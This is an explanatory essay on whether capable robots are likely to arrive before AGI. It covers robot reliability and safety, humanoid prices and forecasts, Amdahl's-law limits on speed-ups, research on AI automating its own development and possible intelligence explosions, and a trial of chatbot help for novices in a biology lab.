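GEN-1 can fold a box in about 12 seconds. Working continuously, it would fold nearly 2,400 in an eight-hour shift, and at a 99% success rate it would spoil about 24 of them. A factory could tolerate that if someone were there to clear up. Ambi's sorting machines also drop a package a few times an hour, and people help them. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in a robot that carried hot pans or lifted patients.

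Some of Generalist's results are better than a 99% success rate. It reports that GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. A robot with a 99% success rate would have about a one in 70 million chance of doing that, so the true rate for this task must be much higher, even if the company reported its best run. Very reliable robots are therefore possible for simple, repeated work, but nobody has shown the same reliability in a different kitchen every day.

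The machinery has to last as well. Reflex, a company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A joint that bent every five seconds would reach that number after a little over three years of continuous work. Dust, grease and rain shorten the life of parts. Second Thoughts reports that a human-sized robot also produces about twice as much heat as a person and can't get rid of it as well.

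### A robot that falls over

Two-legged humanoids also have to be safe near people. Most stay upright by using powerful motors to correct every wobble. If a correction fails, the robot falls with its metal legs still moving fast. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized humanoid that is walking.

Small humanoids seem harmless, but size matters more than one might expect. If every length in a robot is multiplied by s, its mass grows by s³. A robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much, so its limbs carry eight times as much energy at the same speed. A fall is worse still, because the extra weight also drops twice as far:

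energy of a fall = mass × gravity × height, which grows by s³ × s = s⁴

Doubling the height therefore makes a fall sixteen times as energetic.

Engineers can fence the robot off, as factories do with industrial arms, but that gives up much of the reason for building a humanoid, which is to work where people work. A reader who evidently worked for Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, told Brooks that a robot safe enough to leave its enclosure in industrial settings was at most 24 months away, and Brooks replied that he didn't expect it that soon.

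Switching off a humanoid robot doesn't necessarily make it safe, because a humanoid that freezes in mid-step falls over, perhaps onto the person it was helping. A self-driving car in trouble can brake or pull over.

### Cheap robots, few jobs

Price is becoming less of an obstacle. Ludovic Righetti of New York University has a humanoid that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent Chinese one now costs around $50,000. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, from about $82,600 to roughly $23,000, though some of that drop may reflect sales of smaller models.

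Most buyers still don't want humanoids for ordinary work. Over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainers, researchers and companies gathering training data, according to research by Counterpoint cited in The Economist. Companies that buy robots to collect data expect the technology to improve, but their purchases don't show that it is already useful. The remaining robots, under 40% of shipments, may include some that do real jobs, but shipment figures don't show how well they do them.

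The makers of robot software are in a similar position. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence let outside developers train and run its latest models over the internet, but conceded in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that "deploying robots is challenging". Two weeks later, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors were discussing valuing the company at about $20 billion.

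### When might they arrive?

Forecasts of useful robots range from two years to more than ten:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | September 2025 | More than ten years until anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity |
| Sergey Levine, Physical Intelligence | April 2026 | Optimistic, but declines to give a date for real-world use |
| Metaculus (19 forecasters) | June 2026 | Commercially available robots able to build a personal computer by August 2030 |
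| Alex Gajewski, Pantograph | Late 2026 | A robot able to assemble copies of itself in less than two years |

Elon Musk of Tesla, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and other technology leaders expect humanoids to replace factory workers or perform surgery within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Musk and Huang both sell products that depend on this happening. Brooks has a commercial interest too, because his company makes warehouse robots on wheels.

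Nearly all of the forecasts could come true together. A pair of arms bolted to a bench might assemble a computer in 2030 before any humanoid has earned a profit, and one successful assembly would not show that a robot could do it all day. Gajewski reasons that once a robot can reliably perform individual movements, existing AI can chain them into complex tasks. The results with general models support his claim about chaining movements. But his two-year forecast depends on robots performing each movement reliably, and 99% on a few simple tasks is still some way from building a robot.

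### Wheels or legs?

The best argument for humanoids is that people have arranged the world for human bodies. Stairs, door handles, ladders and screwdrivers suit someone with two legs and two hands. A robot of the same shape could take over a job without the workplace being rebuilt. The chief executive of Figure argues that one humanoid can do millions of jobs that would otherwise each need their own kind of robot. A single design would also be cheaper to make in large numbers, and what one robot learned could help all the others.

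Figure also argues that a humanoid should be able to learn directly from videos of people, because it sees from roughly the same height as a person and moves in roughly the same way.

Biswas, who works on humanoids, says they are rarely the right solution today. A wheeled base stays still while the arm works, so the software only has to plan where the arm should go. Each time a legged robot reaches, its balance shifts, so the software must also plan forces and speeds for the whole body. Wheels are also cheaper and more reliable, and can carry a bigger battery. But they can't climb stairs or step over toys on the floor, which matters more in a house than in a warehouse.

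A general set of abilities also doesn't have to belong to one machine. In the same discussion, the roboticist Sabine Hauert suggests that many robots of different shapes could together do what a person does. Dishwashers, for example, already do a household job without being shaped like a person.

The argument from data has become weaker. Generalist's workers wear pincers, so the recordings already match a simple robot gripper. Physical Intelligence's claim about laundry, if it holds up, also suggests that skills can transfer between robots of different shapes. Human form may still help a robot learn from the enormous number of existing videos of people using their bare hands. But Goldberg points out that recovering precise three-dimensional movements from flat video is very difficult, and a humanoid shape doesn't change that.

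The disagreement over whether robots must be humanoid may disappear as the word "humanoid" comes to cover more kinds of robot. Reflex's robot has two arms, pincers and a wheeled pedestal, and people still call it a humanoid. Brooks expects that in fifteen years there will be plenty of "humanoids" with wheels, one or three arms, suction cups, or eyes in their hands.

### Does any embodiment argument need the human form?

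For a definition of AGI that includes physical work, the human form is at most a convenience, and a test that required legs would measure the robot's body rather than its intelligence. Metaculus's general question allows any suitable arms, and even the coffee test needs only a machine that can get around a home and open its cupboards.

If words get their meaning through the senses, a camera on a wheeled robot is as good as one in a humanoid's head. If a system must act to learn about space or causes, it needs to be able to change what it observes, and a gripper lets it do that. Touch would strengthen this learning, but a two-fingered gripper can have touch sensors too.

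The human form matters most to people who want a machine to think as humans do. If our concepts depend on having a front and a back, sitting in chairs and reaching for things, a machine with a different shape might form different concepts. But today's humanoids copy only the human body's shape. They don't get hungry or feel pain, and most have much less sensation in their hands than Madeleine had before she first picked up a bagel.

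In the labour argument, the robot's shape could affect timing, because a humanoid might fit into existing factories and building sites sooner than their owners could rebuild them for other machines. But a machine with four legs and three arms would also work if it could climb the ladders and use the drills.

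## Would a shortage of capable robots slow AI progress?

Robots could affect when AGI arrives even if AI doesn't need them to learn, because the chip factories, data centres and power stations that AI depends on take physical labour to build.

A bottleneck on what AI can do is different from a bottleneck on what it does to the world. Suppose a model designs a promising battery in an afternoon and a laboratory takes two years to test it. The wait delays better batteries, but it doesn't make the model any less capable. If a shortage of electricians leaves a data centre half-finished, however, the next model may itself arrive late. (If the definition of AGI includes physical work, a lack of capable robots delays AGI directly.)

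### The slow part of the job

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit set by tasks that don't get faster. If f is the share of the work that speeds up and s is how many times faster it becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight at a desk and two in a laboratory, so the desk share, f, is 0.8. If AI does the desk work ten times as fast, the eight weeks shrink to 0.8 weeks and the project takes 2.8 weeks. The overall speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if the desk work takes no time, the two weeks in the laboratory remain, and the speed-up is 1 / 0.2 = 5.

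People can get past this limit by reducing the amount of slow work in the project. If better planning halves the number of experiments, the laboratory work takes one week. With desk work ten times as fast, the whole project then takes 1.8 weeks, a speed-up of about 5.6. The laboratory could also run experiments side by side or replace some of them with simulations. None of this helps when every experiment depends on the result of the last one, nobody can predict the results, and each one takes a fixed time. Faster desk work can also add to the laboratory work, because a model that proposes a hundred plausible designs a day creates more to test.

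The same limit applies to economic growth. Suppose half of all working hours go to desk work and half to physical work, and every product needs both in the same proportion. If AI did all the desk work for free, output could at most double, and only after the former desk workers had retrained for physical jobs. Real economies are more flexible, since people can buy more of whatever AI makes cheap. Robots that could do the physical work would remove the limit, so they may matter much more for growth than for AGI.

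### Research on a server

AI research involves few physical steps, because its experiments run on computers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes giving a team of Claude agents an open problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, and none required physical work.

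In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leading" means that the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic calculated these figures from its own records, including Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check them. The company plans to give independent evaluators about as much access as its employees have, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

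The 26% is a share of the work, so it doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If it were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), though Claude's help with the rest of the work would add to this. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

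The slowest step in AI development is now often human work at a computer, which robots would not speed up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces code faster than people can review it, which Anthropic calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. In response, Anthropic has started having Claude review every proposed change too. When the company tested this automated reviewer on old code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

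### Does the loop sustain itself?

If AI research needs few hands, AI might improve itself faster and faster without waiting for the physical world. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong this effect would have to be. Better models do better research, the research finds more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms produce better models. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their simplest calculation, this happens when

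return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is estimated at about 1. The estimated effect of algorithms on capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, is about 6.5. The remaining term is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity, and it must therefore be more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

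Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made the company's researchers four times as productive in that time, as the staff poll suggests, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but also that each point has lately raised productivity by more. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so soon.

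*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress below the threshold can still be fast because other things also drive it. One is computing power, which depends on physical production. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. People and conventional machines achieved that growth with almost no help from humanoids, so a shortage of general-purpose robots has evidently not been a severe constraint so far.

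A shortage of capable robots could slow AI progress if computing power has to keep growing at its current rate. By one estimate, experiments took about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, so more ideas may be of little use without more chips to test them on. There is also evidence that better algorithms help most in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme illustration in which capability eventually stops improving if computing power stops growing, however good the algorithms become.

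Anthropic also lists chip production and the expansion of the electricity grid among the things that could stall AI progress. More robots would ease only some of these constraints. Chip factories already rely heavily on specialised machines, and a humanoid robot can't do the job of a missing one. Robots also wouldn't overcome local opposition to data centres, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

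### From software to factories

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has described how AI could speed up its own development in stages. In 2025 its researchers Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Hadshar and Davidson then described an "industrial explosion", in which factories build more factories. The need for hands grows at each stage:

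| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Need for physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and training methods | Almost none |
| Chip technology | The design of chips | Some, to make and test new designs |
| Chip production | The number of chip factories | A great deal |
| Industrial | The number of robots and factories of every kind | Most of the work |

A company can use a better algorithm within days, but a new chip design takes many months to reach production, and a chip factory takes years to build.

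The software feedback loop is the main challenge to the view that AGI must wait for robots. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI able to fully automate AI research could set off a runaway loop without additional chips. They consider two obstacles, that training a model from scratch takes months and that experiments can use a lot of computing power, and find possible ways around both. If they are right, Forethought points out, hardware limits would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. A robot shortage would then affect only what happened after AI reached that point.

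Cunningham and colleagues' estimate describes research that AI has only partly automated, so it doesn't refute this. The evidence that better algorithms need larger training runs is a more serious objection. If that pattern continues, a software loop might run for a while and then have to wait for more computing capacity to be built.

Hadshar and Davidson describe an industrial explosion in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and makes them much more productive. In the second, robots take over the physical work. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that fully automated factories could then reproduce themselves about once a year using current physical technology. In the third, very small machines could build things even faster.

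Doubling every year is extremely fast for industry, but the time needed to build a large fleet also depends on its starting size. A fleet of 10,000 robots that doubled every year would reach about ten million after ten years and a billion after about 17. If capable robots are scarce when AI is ready to use them, AI's effects on the physical economy could lag by a decade, unless people do the work instead or ordinary factories first build a much larger fleet.

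80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* also describes three loops that begin with AI improving AI. It assumes a capable digital worker will exist and doesn't predict when. These sequences therefore describe what could follow if AGI came before robots, but they are not independent evidence that AGI will come first.

### People as the hands of AI

The world has more than three billion workers, and nearly all of them have better hands than any robot. An AI without a body could ask them to lay cable, replace a pump or run an experiment, and they could describe what happened or show it through a camera. Ma and Narayanan imagined a helper doing this for one agent. If AI took over much of the world's desk work, many more people might be available for manual jobs.

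Telling someone what to do doesn't give them the skill to do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Everyone could search the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models of the time. They worked for eight weeks without human guidance, and the main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks.

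In the trial, 4 of the 77 people with language models finished (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out the possibility that the models more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by three-quarters.

Other results were more favourable to the models. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, people with the models had a higher success rate than people without them. A combined analysis of all the tasks, which the researchers added afterwards, suggested that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the result was also consistent with no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone else's hands taught them things that written advice did not.

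The trial is good evidence that giving beginners a chatbot did not make them competent technicians in the summer of 2025. It is weaker evidence about AI working through skilled technicians, which is how a research company would probably use it. The models are also several generations old, and some of the trouble came from their wrong answers, which better models might avoid even if the users' manual skills were no better.

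The lack of robots with skilled hands is less of a problem for AI research itself, because human electricians and technicians already do the manual work in data centres. These workers are in limited supply, but training more of them is a familiar task. It takes months or years, and most forecasts put robots that could replace them further away than that.

### AI that trains robots

AI can also help to end the robot shortage. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) connected coding agents to eight workstations, each with two robot arms. The agents first used human feedback to write software that kept the arms within safe limits, judged whether each attempt had succeeded and reset the workspace for the next one. Then, without human help, they read research papers, rewrote the training code, tested the result on the arms, studied the recordings and repeated the process.

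In this way the agents developed control programs that succeeded 99% of the time at tasks such as placing pins in 4-millimetre holes and cutting a cable tie. Notes from the pin task also helped them learn to seat a graphics processor in a motherboard, a small part of building the hardware AI runs on.

The 99% figure allows for eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on only about 40% of them would reach it. Xiao and colleagues point out that the attempts are not independent, because the robot sees each failure and can recover from it, which is itself a useful skill. Still, this is a much easier standard than succeeding almost every time on the first try, and the difference would matter in a factory that needs speed.

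The physical world also slowed the agents down. All three coding agents that Xiao and colleagues compared could push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed with a real block, whose friction and movement varied from one trial to the next. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for the real task from about five hours to two, a speed-up of only 2.5 times. Amdahl's law would give about the same result if 70% of the work went eight times as fast and the rest didn't speed up. With more robots, the agents spent more of their time reading one another's work and less running experiments.

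The agents improved the robots' software, within tasks and safety limits that people had set. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns against treating such results, or designs tested only in simulation, as evidence that robots can redesign their own bodies. Hardware may be harder to improve quickly. A machine that bends a wire once a second needs about 230 days to test it against Reflex's target of 20 million bends. An AI could test a thousand designs in parallel or bend the wires faster, but more reasoning wouldn't shorten the test at that speed.

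### Which comes first?

Those who expect AGI before capable robots can cite the current state of AI. Second Thoughts observes that almost all of the visible progress is in work done inside a computer, while robots appear mostly in test facilities and demonstration videos. Erdil's evolutionary argument predicts this order, and Forethought's software loop would widen the gap. Enormous numbers of AI systems could then do robotics research, as a few coding agents already do in ENPIRE. People would do the physical work in the meantime.

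People who think AGI needs a body, such as Tan and Jaiswal, must expect capable robots to come before AGI, unless a simulated body is enough. Ma and Narayanan reject the claim that AGI needs a body, but still expect embodied systems to reach AGI first because a good enough simulated world is so hard to build.

Another reason, which doesn't depend on any theory of mind, is that a robot can be useful long before AI is general, as Goldberg's sorting machines show. A machine that cleans hotel rooms reliably doesn't need to do research mathematics or judge well which experiments to run. If robot hands improve quickly and AI remains poor at long projects that are hard to check, robots could be common while most people still deny that AGI exists. The Economist says workable humanoids "do not look far off", although it notes that AI's biggest effect on the physical world so far is the data centre.

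Whether capable robots are forecast to arrive before or after AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Metaculus's median forecast for robots that can build a personal computer is August 2030. That is about three years after its latest date for "weakly general" AI, but about three months before its latest date for a general AI system. It is also some twenty years before the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI under their stricter definition.

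General AI and capable robots may also arrive gradually, each speeding up the other. General models already control robots and write their training code, and robots could in time help build the data centres those models run on. So far, the models have helped robotics more than robots have helped AI. A robot shortage would slow AI mainly if progress came to depend on building chip factories and power stations faster than people can.
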